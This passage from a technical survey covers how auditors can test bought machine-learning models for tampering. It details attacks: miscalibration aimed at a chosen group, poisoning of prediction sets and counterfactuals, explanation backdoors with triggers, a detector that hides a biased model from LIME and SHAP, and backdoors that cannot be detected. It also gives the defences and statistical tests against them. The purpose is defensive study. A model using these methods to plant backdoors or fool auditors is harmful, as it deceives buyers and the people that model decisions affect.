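C is the number of labels, and ε sets the gap between the correct label's target probability and that of each other label. With 20 labels and ε = 0.15, the target is 19% for the correct label and 4% for each of the others. The model still predicts the correct label, but with so little confidence that the case would go to review under any sensible threshold.

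Rabanser and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets. One was CIFAR-100, which they regrouped into 20 broad classes. The willows in the table are one kind of tree in that dataset.

| Task and targeted group | Group's share | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Gap in the targeted bin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in one region | 5.3% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 3.3% → 9.1% | 37 points |
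| CIFAR-100, willows | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 6.6% → 18.2% | 58 points |
| Age from a photograph, white men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7% → 17.3% | 33 points |
| Loan repayment, under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9% → 2.9% | 11 points |
| Income, married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 9 points |

Accuracy within the targeted groups changed by less than 0.2 points, so even an auditor who checked accuracy group by group would find nothing.

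The detector Confidential Guardian measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence bin on a reference set and raises an alarm if any gap exceeds a limit. A cryptographic proof guards against made-up scores while keeping the model's weights secret.

The limit is hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 1% to 3%. With a 3% limit, the auditor would reject three of the five untouched models in the table and accept the tampered loan and income models. Checking each bin against a 3-point limit would catch all five tampered models, but it would still reject those three untouched ones, because the worst bin is always at least as far off as the average. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend first measuring the usual error on representative data, which is better than relying on a fixed number. Because miscalibration can have innocent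 causes, they treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation.

A supplier can also make the attack milder. With ε = 0.8, the target confidence for willows was 81%, and the model's ECE was 6.8%, close to the untouched model's 6.6%. The gap in the targeted bin was still 12 points. If a business reviews every case below 90% confidence, 81% is low enough to delay the people it wants to avoid.

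The detector depends even more on who is in the reference set. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the set, the attack became harder to detect on every dataset. With the whole group removed, the model was still slightly underconfident, probably because the attack also lowered confidence on similar cases outside the group. An auditor can't rely on such a small effect, so the reference set has to include the groups that a supplier might have reason to target.

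Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone who controls a network can add neurons that change its scores inside a chosen region without changing any other output. A supplier could therefore train the network honestly, keep honest records and add these neurons afterwards, so inspecting the training data would not reveal the change.

### Why a small group barely moves the average

A short calculation shows how little a small group can affect ECE. For each prediction, let d be 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, minus its confidence. ECE is then

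ECE = (1/N) Σₘ |sum of d in bin m|

Changing a prediction's confidence can remove its old d from one bin and add a new d to another. Since d is always between −1 and 1, the removal and the addition each change ECE by at most 1/N. Tampering that affects only a share q of the data can therefore change ECE by at most 2q. If q is 1%, that is at most 2 percentage points, which a test with 500 images could easily miss among the chance variation.

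The CIFAR-100 increase exceeds this bound. Willows are 1% of the images, so changing their confidence alone could have raised ECE from 6.6% to at most 8.6%, but the table lists 18.2%. At least 9.6 points of the increase must have another cause. The other four increases are within their bounds.

Rabanser and colleagues' appendix does not explain the discrepancy. It does mention that confidence also falls just outside the targeted group, which could raise ECE if many other images were affected. The additional training also came after the supplier had calibrated the model, so it may have disturbed calibration for the other 99%.

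The increase could also come from an unweighted formula, although Rabanser and colleagues give the usual weighted one and nothing in their paper suggests that they used the other. *Package 'calibratr'* (Marinho, 2026) describes a version of the calibration error that counts every bin equally, however few predictions it holds. The 2q bound does not apply to that version, because a few willows in an otherwise empty bin could raise the average considerably. The jump to 18.2% is therefore poor evidence that an overall ECE can expose tampering with 1% of cases.

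Checking bins separately helps when the targeted group ends up at a confidence level with few other cases. With 20 labels, the willows moved to about 19% confidence, where there were few other cases, and the gap was 58 points. A two-label model's confidence can't go below 50%, so the loan applicants moved to about 60% and mixed with genuinely uncertain cases, which reduced the gap in their bin to 11 points.

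Measuring confidence and accuracy within the group avoids the dilution. The model was 94% accurate on the targeted loan applicants, with a target confidence of 60%. An auditor could detect that 34-point gap with a few dozen of these applicants, but it is harder to guess which combination of age, credit score and loan purpose to test.

### Poisoned prediction sets

Some systems express uncertainty as a set of possible labels instead of a percentage, with a larger set indicating more uncertainty. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The user runs the trained model on labelled calibration data and records the score it gives each image's correct label. The user then sets a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 15%, an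 image scored 70% "normal", 20% "benign" and 10% "malignant" would get the set {normal, benign}.

The 90% guarantee holds on average if the calibration data and the new cases come from the same source. It holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. Poisoning only the training data therefore normally leaves average coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) intact, and an auditor who checks only coverage would miss the attack.

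In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) exploited this by poisoning only the training data. Their attacker does not know the model's weights or training data but can train a similar model on public images. The attacker then adds a limited number of altered images to the supplier's training set. These images are designed to change the size of the prediction sets for chosen targets while keeping the predicted labels correct and the true labels in the prediction sets.

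On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues altered 2% of the training images by up to 16/255 per pixel. The average set of possible labels for the target images shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to about 1.04. A doctor who reviews only images with several possible labels would skip most of these. Coverage and predicted labels stayed close to those of an unpoisoned model. Altering only 0.5% of the images still shrank the sets by 36 to 38%. Random noise on 2% of the images also shrank the sets, though by less than 32%, so some of the effect did not depend on careful design. On TinyImageNet, the attacker enlarged the sets instead, which would send more images to review.

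Existing defences weakened the attack without stopping it, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling them ineffective. With the standard method of building sets, the attack reduced set size by 46% when there was no defence and by 34% to 39% under three defences. With another method, the reduction fell from 49% to 24% under the best defence.

An attacker who can alter the calibration data can break the coverage guarantee. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) explains how a few altered items can raise the threshold and exclude correct labels. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is at roughly the 100th-lowest score. If an attacker raises the 50 lowest scores far enough, the threshold moves to what was the 150th-lowest score, and coverage drops to about 85%. A buyer can prevent this by calibrating on its own reference set and keeping that set from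 the supplier. Someone who knows the calibration data could train a model to behave differently on it than on new cases, as Scholten and Günnemann point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024).

Scholten and Günnemann's defence limits the influence of each training item. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and uses the share of votes for a label as that label's score. An altered image can then affect only a few of the votes. The defence also divides the calibration data into parts, builds a prediction set from each and combines the sets by vote. They use the votes to calculate whether a given number of changes could add a label to a particular prediction set or remove one.

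The defence protects much better against poisoned calibration data than against poisoned training data. On CIFAR-10, with four poisoned calibration items, more than 93% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a label, and the sets contained 0.94 labels on average (some were empty). With four changes to the training data, only about 34% had that guarantee, and the sets contained 3.18 labels on average.

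Li and colleagues' smallest attack altered 0.5% of the training images, or roughly 250. Scholten and Günnemann count each altered image as one deletion and one addition, so the attack would count as about 500 changes, far more than the four in their example. The defence might still weaken such an attack in practice, but the guarantee does not cover it.

### How much altered data alone can do

There is little evidence that someone can spoil a model's calibration through its training data alone. Li and colleagues provide the most direct experiments, but they changed the size of prediction sets for chosen images, not ECE. Lee and colleagues' attacker also controls the training settings on its own devices, and they leave a version that changes only data or labels to future work. Mirage requires control of the whole training process.

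Rabanser and colleagues expect that flipped labels or noisy inputs could also lower confidence, but think such an attack would be harder to tune and might reduce accuracy. If a two-label model learned the frequencies in its data exactly, randomly flipping 10% of one group's labels would lower its confidence on that group's clear cases from 100% to 90% without changing its predictions. But large networks can memorise the flipped labels instead, and neither team tested the idea. For now, a buyer has more reason to worry about calibration when a supplier is dishonest or many parties train a model together than when a supplier has only collected some bad data.

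### Changes to inputs after delivery

Good calibration on ordinary inputs also doesn't protect a model from inputs that someone alters later. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, used a few queries to find input changes that badly distorted a model's confidence without changing its predictive performance. Defences and recalibration gave only limited protection. Emde et al., in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how bad calibration could become under such changes, using exact formulas for the Brier score and approximate bounds for ECE.

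Language models have the same weakness. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), tampering with the pages given to one model cut its accuracy from 95% to 37%, while its average confidence was still 83%.

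## Testing whether explanations can be trusted

People who tamper with a model can target its explanations as well as its confidence scores, often with little effect on accuracy. This matters because a reviewer who doubts a confidence score may look at the explanation instead. Explanations are harder to test than confidence, because a labelled test set contains the right answer for each case but not the right explanation.

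### What the common methods compute

A gradient map is a heat map of the gradient at each pixel. GradCAM, a popular related method, uses one of the network's last layers and highlights broad regions instead of single pixels.

LIME and SHAP need only the model's scores. LIME makes many random variations of one input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's weights are the attribution. SHAP estimates how far each feature moves the prediction from its average over a set of background data. For a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is

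φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of feature j in the background data)

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to the score for every $1,000 of income. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets an income attribution of +0.10 if the background data average $30,000, and −0.10 if they average $50,000. Income counts in the applicant's favour in one explanation and against them in the other, although the model and the application are the same.

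A partial dependence plot describes the whole model. To plot it for age, the auditor sets everyone's age in a dataset to 40, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages:

PD(z) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with the chosen feature set to z)

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse a decision, for example "with $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan". The size of that change is the cost of recourse. DeepFool solves nearly the same problem by searching for the smallest change that flips an image's label, but a refused applicant would have to make the change in real life.

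### False plots from an unaltered model

A partial dependence plot depends on both the model and a dataset, and an auditor may have to get the dataset from the supplier. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) altered the dataset used to compute the plot but not the model, so the model's accuracy could not change. This attack takes place after training, although some later papers describe it as an attack on training data.

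Suppose a model's prediction is age multiplied by blood pressure, each on a scale where zero is a typical value. PD(z), the plot's value at age z, is then z times the average blood pressure in the dataset. If that average is 0.5, the plot rises with age. If the supplier lowers every patient's recorded blood pressure by 1, the average becomes −0.5 and the plot falls with age, even though the ages are unchanged. If the model instead added separate contributions from age and blood pressure, the altered data would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

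Baniecki and colleagues searched for such datasets in two ways. For neural networks, they used gradients and could turn a rising curve into a falling one, or the reverse. For other models, they used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's predictions. The algorithm adds random noise to copies of the dataset, swaps columns between them and keeps the copies whose plots are closest to the one the attacker wants.

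In one example, a developer wants to hide that a heart disease model uses the patient's sex. Baniecki and colleagues altered three other variables and produced a plot that was level at about 0.5 for both sexes. A different alteration raised the figure to about 0.7, which would make the same model look biased. The two alterations shifted the variables' distributions by an average of 0.026 and 0.023, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. If those averages include the ten unaltered variables, the three altered ones shifted about four times as much as the average, so an auditor should compare distributions one variable at a time.

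Simple models were harder to misrepresent. The genetic algorithm also searched for the age curve most unlike the original. The squared distance it reached, in millionths, was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. Under the paper's definition of distance, the neural network's curve typically moved by only about 2 percentage points, a much smaller change than in the example with sex.

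The attack works only if the auditor has no access to the original data. An auditor who computes the plot on their own reference set avoids it.

### Training data that make a refusal harder to reverse

*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack by an outsider who can add examples to the training data. Suppose a refused applicant would need $2,000 more income to get a loan. The attacker adds invented applicants whose incomes are just above the level needed for approval and labels them as refused. When the lender retrains the model, its decision boundary moves away from the real applicant, who might now need $5,000 more income instead of $2,000.

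The attacker places the invented cases by computing counterfactuals for refused people near the boundary and adding points along and beyond the suggested changes. The attacker needs the model's predictions and a program that computes counterfactuals, but doesn't have to know how the model works internally.

Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of model, three datasets (credit, diabetes and crime) and four counterfactual methods. The median cost of recourse rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. This count somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the team chose a poisoning level for each method that produced a clear effect. A level of 10% was enough for two of the methods, while the other two, which try to suggest only realistic changes, needed 20% and 40%. The three failures all involved the method that needed 40%.

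They also poisoned only one group's data, with groups defined by sex or race. This widened the difference in recourse cost between the groups in 35 of 36 combinations, though it often took more poison and had a smaller effect.

Predictive performance fell as the amount of poison grew, and it fell most when the attack targeted everyone. An accuracy test could therefore catch a heavy version of this attack. Two standard outlier detectors run on the training data found a smaller share of the poisoned examples than random guessing would have.

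The counterfactuals are correct because the poisoned model does require the applicant to have $5,000 more, so they will pass any test of whether the explanation matches the model. Robustness tests could make the poisoned model look better, since refused applicants are now further from the decision boundary. The auditor has to measure how much refused applicants must change to be approved and compare this with reference models, separately for each group that an attacker might target.

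### Weights that produce false explanations

A supplier who controls training can make a model's explanations misleading. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon continued training a finished network until it swapped the explanations of two classes, or gave explanations unlike the originals. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) notes that the network kept its high accuracy. Noppel also describes work by Dimanov and colleagues, who made a model give low importance to sensitive features while its predictions stayed nearly the same.

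According to Noppel, Anders and colleagues went further and proved that a model with such a false explanation always exists. A network can keep its answers on real data and change its behaviour elsewhere, like the two screening models that agreed on every available image. Gradients depend on how the network behaves away from the real data.

Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial variations of an input, which often look unlike real data. The supplier can add a detector that sends real applications to a biased model and artificial ones to a harmless model. LIME and SHAP then describe the harmless model, while the biased model still decides real applications. If the detector makes no mistakes, those decisions are the same as they would be without it, so accuracy doesn't change.

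### A trigger that changes the explanation

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced models whose explanations become false only when the input contains a trigger. Noppel's dissertation gives detailed results. The attacker controls the whole training process, starts from an ordinary network and trains it further with this loss:

(1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distance between the explanation and a target

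The target is the original network's explanation for ordinary images, and whatever explanation the attacker wants to show for images with the trigger. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation matters relative to the label.

The trigger in the main CIFAR-10 experiment was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. It made the heat map show a square, whatever the image contained. The network's accuracy on ordinary images was 91.9% before the attack and between 91.0% and 91.8% afterwards, depending on the explanation method and the distance measure. A buyer with 500 test images could not detect such a small drop. Accuracy on images with the trigger was lower, between 81.6% and 89.3%, but the buyer would have no such images.

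A square looks odd to anyone who reads the map, so a more practical version of the attack changes the label but leaves the map as it would have been without the trigger. At least 99.8% of triggered images got the attacker's label. The attack also defeated two backdoor defences that use GradCAM to locate the trigger. One of them, Februus, paints over the area that GradCAM highlights. It cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the new backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

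Noppel also attacked a classifier that detects malicious Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which a developer can add to an app without changing how it works. When a malicious app contained the trigger, the classifier always labelled it safe, and the ten features it presented as most important were almost exactly the attacker's list of harmless ones. On ordinary apps, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (0.679 to 0.672). Precision fell from 0.66 to 0.57 and recall rose from 0.70 to 0.81, though both varied a lot over ten runs.

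Baniecki and Biecek describe the reverse arrangement, in which a network gives false explanations by default and the original ones when the trigger is present. A supplier could use such a trigger to show the original explanations in a demonstration.

### Changing the input slightly

To test local stability, the auditor computes the explanation e(x) of an input x, changes the input slightly without changing its label, and computes the explanation again. The result is the largest ratio found:

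S(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x′ ranges over inputs within a set distance of x that get the same label. Noppel explains that the labels must match because "Why is this a cat?" and "Why is this a dog?" are different questions, so different answers don't indicate a fault. The auditor should first put all explanations on the same scale, because only the relative importance of features matters. If the ratio never exceeds some constant K, the explanation satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

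The ratio needs a minimum input change as well as a maximum. For example, a model's score might be the larger of two features. At (0.50, 0.49) the gradient gives all the importance to the first feature, and at (0.50, 0.51) it gives all of it to the second. Both explanations are correct. But the explanation changes by about 1.41 and the input by 0.02, so the ratio is about 71. If the inputs were a hundred times closer together, the ratio would be about 7,100, and it grows without limit as they get closer.

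As with robustness, random changes are a weaker test than a deliberate search. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues in which nearly invisible changes to an image drastically altered its explanation map but not the model's output. It also describes a manipulated model that gives some groups much easier recourse after a slight change to their data, but looks fair to an auditor who tests only the original records. A local stability test could expose that model if the search found the right change.

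### Repeating the calculation

Some explanation methods give a different answer each time they run. LIME draws its variations of the input at random, and Goethals and colleagues report that several counterfactual programs also return different results when rerun with nothing else changed. A supplier could run such a program repeatedly and show the customer whichever result it prefers.

The auditor can run each explanation 20 times with different random seeds and count how often the same features rank highest. If the top features change from run to run, the auditor can increase the number of variations per run to reduce random error. For SHAP, the auditor should also draw several background samples from the reference set. If a feature's attribution changes sign, as in the income example, the supplier needs to state which background it used and why. Fixing the seed, the number of variations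 and the background before the test prevents anyone from choosing among the results.

### Comparing methods

In Noppel's experiments, comparing explanation methods could expose an attack that targeted only one of them. When the attacker trained the network to show a square in simple gradient maps, the average distance from the square was 0.12 for those maps but more than 1.5 for GradCAM and a related method. An auditor who compared a triggered image's simple gradient map with a map from either other method would have noticed the conflict. But the attacker could also train against all three methods at once. The network was then 91% accurate on ordinary images and 80% accurate on triggered ones, and the average distance from the square was at most 0.16 for each method.

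Similarly, averaging maps over 50 noisy copies of the image weakened the attack slightly, but the attack worked as well as before once the attacker included the averaging in training. An attacker can't prepare for every method, so it helps if the auditor doesn't announce which ones they will use.

Explanation methods also disagree when nobody has tampered with anything, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Goethals and colleagues ran several programs that generate counterfactual explanations on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Eight programs returned an answer, and no two answers were the same. One changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. Whether any given feature appeared in the explanation therefore depended on the program.

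Each program's answer may be a real way to reverse the decision, so a bank that picked the most convenient one would not be lying. Disagreement between counterfactuals is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than a deletion test in which removing a supposedly important feature does not affect the decision.

### Checking the explanation against the model

In a deletion test, the auditor removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. Suppose a model is 92% confident that an image shows a tumour. Replacing the top-ranked 10% of pixels with a neutral colour lowers its confidence to 35%, while replacing a random 10% lowers it only to 88%. This shows that the explanation identified pixels the model uses. If confidence fell only to 88% in both cases, the explanation would be misleading or useless.

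The random comparison is necessary because an image with missing pixels looks strange, and a model's confidence may drop for that reason alone. Strange inputs are a worse problem with the hidden detector of Slack and colleagues, which could classify the edited records as artificial and send them to the harmless model, so the test would confirm the false explanation. The auditor can make the edits harder to detect by changing one feature of a real record to the value in another real person's similar record.

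Weight randomisation checks the explanation software. The auditor replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, usually a layer at a time, and recomputes the explanation map. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. The check would expose a program that outputs the edges in an image as an explanation, but not the retrained networks of Heo or Noppel, because random weights also erase the manipulation and the map changes as it should.

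The auditor needs the weights for this check and should run the explanation software on their own machine, because a company that returns explanations from its own server can invent them. Baniecki and Biecek report that users would need an impractically large number of queries to detect one such manipulation.

### What each test would catch

The table covers the case where the auditor does not have the trigger. It lists reference models as a separate test because they are the main way to detect that recourse has become harder.

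| Test | Can expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local stability | Explanations or recourse that jump after a tiny change | False explanations that stay the same; costlier recourse; triggers |
| New seeds and background samples | Explanations picked from many runs; a misleading background | Manipulation inside the model |
| Agreement between methods | Weights retrained against one method; sometimes a hidden detector | Weights retrained against every method used; costlier recourse; triggers |
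| Weight randomisation | Software whose output does not depend on the model | All the manipulations of data and weights described above |
| Deletion | False attributions from retrained weights | A detector that recognises edited inputs; costlier recourse; triggers |
| Auditor's own reference set | Altered data behind a partial dependence plot | Manipulation inside the model |
| Comparison with reference models | Costlier recourse; unusual explanations on ordinary inputs | Triggers; changes smaller than normal variation |

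Triggers get past every row, since a model with a trigger can behave normally on everything the auditor tests.

### How much a stability score is worth

A serious objection to using stability as a sign of honesty is that honest explanations can be unstable. The model that returns the larger of two features has honest explanations but a terrible stability score. Apicella and colleagues trained equally accurate networks that often ranked different features highest, although nobody had tampered with them. False explanations can also be perfectly stable. A lender's software that always cites "short employment history" gets a ratio of zero. Noppel's triggered network is close to this extreme, because it was trained to show the same square for every triggered image.

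No single pass mark suits every model. A linear model's gradient map is the same for every input, so it always scores zero, even if the model uses a feature it shouldn't. A fixed limit would therefore favour simple models and constant explanations, and reject many unpoisoned neural networks. It would be better to compare the delivered model with reference models, using the same explanation method and settings. An unusually high score would then be a reason to investigate, and so would an unusually low one, since a supplier may have trained the model to give uniform explanations.

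Unstable explanations matter to users even when nobody has cheated. If two nearly identical applicants get different reasons for a refusal, at least one of them may spend a year improving the wrong thing. Goethals and colleagues draw on a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. Several conflicting explanations can help a developer debug their own model, but they are a problem when a bank chooses which one to give to a customer who might sue.

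A good stability score means only that similar cases get similar explanations. To find out whether an explanation is true, the auditor has to change the input and see what the model does. This is easiest with counterfactual explanations. If a lender says that $5,000 more income would have changed the decision, the auditor can add $5,000 to the income on the application and run the model again.

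## False alarms, hidden triggers and suppliers who know the tests

The auditor still has to interpret the scores from all the checks described so far, because these checks can give a sound model a bad score or a tampered model a good one.

### Rejecting a model without accusing anyone

An acceptance test has to determine only whether a model is good enough to use, not whether someone tampered with it. If a classifier mislabels scans whenever the scanner is noisy, a hospital can reject it without knowing whether the cause was poisoned data or an unlucky random seed. Evidence of tampering matters for other decisions, such as whether to sue the supplier or stop using its other products.

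That evidence is hard to get. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in the ImageNet training photographs without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to another image. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could have the same effect. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". They conclude that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports that most planted backdoors have natural counterparts in models that nobody had poisoned.

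False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA on checking models that an organisation has bought from someone else. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes 19,264 models that the test team trained, about half of them with backdoors, so that research groups could develop detectors. The detectors often reacted to ordinary errors in poorly trained models, or to shortcuts that clean models had learned, such as associating cows with grass.

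False alarms matter more when tampering is rare. Suppose one in 100 delivered models has been tampered with, and a check flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 that had been tampered with and about 50 that hadn't, so an accusation based on a flag would be correct only about 15% of the time.

### Working out what is normal

The level that a buyer requires depends on the intended use, but the normal range depends on how honestly trained models behave. To find that range, the auditor trains several reference models on trusted data, using the supplier's stated design and settings and a different random seed each time. Each one then goes through exactly the same tests as the delivered model. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the lower limit of the normal range is

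limit = mean − t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of reference models, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean with five reference models, 1.9 with ten and 1.8 with twenty.

Le and Cao trained ten networks for each task, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. At one perturbation size, their networks for spotting frost on Mars had proofs for an average of 67.5% of images, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which puts the limit at about 58%. For their digit networks at the most variable size, the limit is below zero, so a network with no proofs would count as normal. At a slightly smaller size the limit rises to about 39%, although scores that vary this much are unlikely to follow a bell curve. The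 auditor should therefore find a size at which the reference models' scores are high and similar, and fix that size before testing the delivered model.

The reference models should also match the supplier's training settings. Reese and colleagues found that many backdoor detectors still worked when the architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. If the supplier won't disclose its settings, the auditor can train reference models with various plausible ones, but this will widen the normal range.

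Training all the reference models on the supplier's data can hide poisoning, because they may all be as fragile as the delivered model. An auditor learns more by training one group on the supplier's data and another on trusted data. If only the first group is fragile, the supplier's data are probably at fault. If both groups are sound and the delivered model is fragile, the likelier explanations are an unlucky seed, something else that happened in training, or a supplier that handed over a clean version of its data.

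Many buyers can't train any reference models. The alternatives support weaker conclusions.

| Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the product | A sudden change after an update | All versions may share the fault, and honest retraining also changes scores |
| Rival products | Whether a better score is achievable | Designs differ, and suppliers may have used the same poisoned public data |
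| A fixed threshold based on the intended use | Whether to accept the model | Gives no information about the cause of a failure |

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used unrelated models as a baseline to test whether one language model derives from another. They warn that the result depends on choosing suitable models for comparison. To decide whether to accept a model, though, a fixed threshold is usually best, and testing rival products can show whether that threshold is realistic.

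### Forty chances of a false alarm

An auditor who checks ten classes on four measures makes 40 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A sound model would therefore have an 87% chance of failing at least one comparison, and would fail two on average. Comparisons that share test images are not fully independent, which usually lowers the 87% somewhat, but the chance remains far above 5%.

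The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. Each comparison then raises an alarm only at the 0.125% level, and the overall risk stays at or below 5% even if the comparisons are related. The correction makes the audit less sensitive, because a score has to be 3.02 standard errors below its expected value to raise an alarm, rather than the 1.64 required at the 5% level. If tampering lowers one score by three standard errors, the chance of catching it drops from 91% to 49%. Getting back to 91% takes slightly more than twice as many test images.

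Holm's correction is a little less strict than Bonferroni's. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. This never raises fewer alarms than Bonferroni, but it has no advantage when only one score is abnormal.

More images don't help when the variation comes from random seeds. If the auditor ranks the delivered model among n reference models, the false-alarm rate of a single comparison can't go below 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.125% would take 799 reference models. The auditor can instead combine the 40 comparisons, as with certified radii, by ranking the models by their largest deviation on any score, measured in units of that score's normal spread. Nineteen reference models are then enough for the 5% level.

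When the variation comes from the choice of images, the auditor can keep the 5% level and repeat only the failed comparisons on new images. A sound model has about a 10% chance of failing at least one comparison twice, and the auditor catches a drop of three standard errors 83% of the time. This method catches far more drops than a Bonferroni correction, with a somewhat higher risk of a false alarm.

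Searching for the worst-calibrated group is also multiple testing, because it checks many groups even if the auditor reports only one. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) deals with this by scrambling which calibration errors go with which inputs and repeating the search. Any gap found in the scrambled data is due to chance. The gaps found in the real data were substantially larger, so chance was not a good explanation for them.

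### What ordinary test data leaves out

If a model makes no errors of a given kind on 3,000 random cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below about 0.1% on cases from the same source. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that tampering with a model's confidence became hard to detect when the reference set did not include the targeted group.

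A trigger may never occur in ordinary data. An 8-by-8 patch of black and white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion, so an auditor can't try them all. Trigger inversion, the method behind Neural Cleanse, instead searches for a pattern that changes the label. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. But a trigger that changes only the explanation, as Noppel's white square did, leaves no changed label for this search to detect.

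### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searching would not find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company can use a secret key to work out how to change the last digits of a requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan, and it sells this service to applicants.

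Their first theorem concerns auditors who can only query the model. It applies to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. The company adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the output if it is. Anyone can check a signature, but producing one requires a secret key, and without that key no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. An auditor who can read the network might notice the routine, since the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't activate it.

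The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It applies to particular networks with one hidden layer, including networks of the form

label = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest supplier picks the vectors gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier picks vectors that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the label flips. To tell these vectors from truly random ones, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and use as a basis for newer encryption methods.

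This limits what robustness tests can establish. Even if honest training always produced a perfectly robust model of this kind, a supplier could deliver one whose label for any input could be flipped by a small change, and no efficient test could tell the two models apart. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a class of deep networks with a restricted design. In that result, the backdoor makes different inputs produce almost the same output.

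A model with an undetectable backdoor has to behave like an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs. If it were noticeably more overconfident, or noticeably worse at handling fog, an auditor with suitable data and reference models could tell the difference. The theorems therefore don't cover tampering that affects ordinary users, and they don't imply that all backdoors are undetectable.

Outside attackers find it harder to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, so an auditor with the full model and equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor won't work either. Experiments on four language models agreed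 with the proof, and every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. However, the auditor needs examples with and without the trigger, which are rarely available before an incident. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key or write to the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

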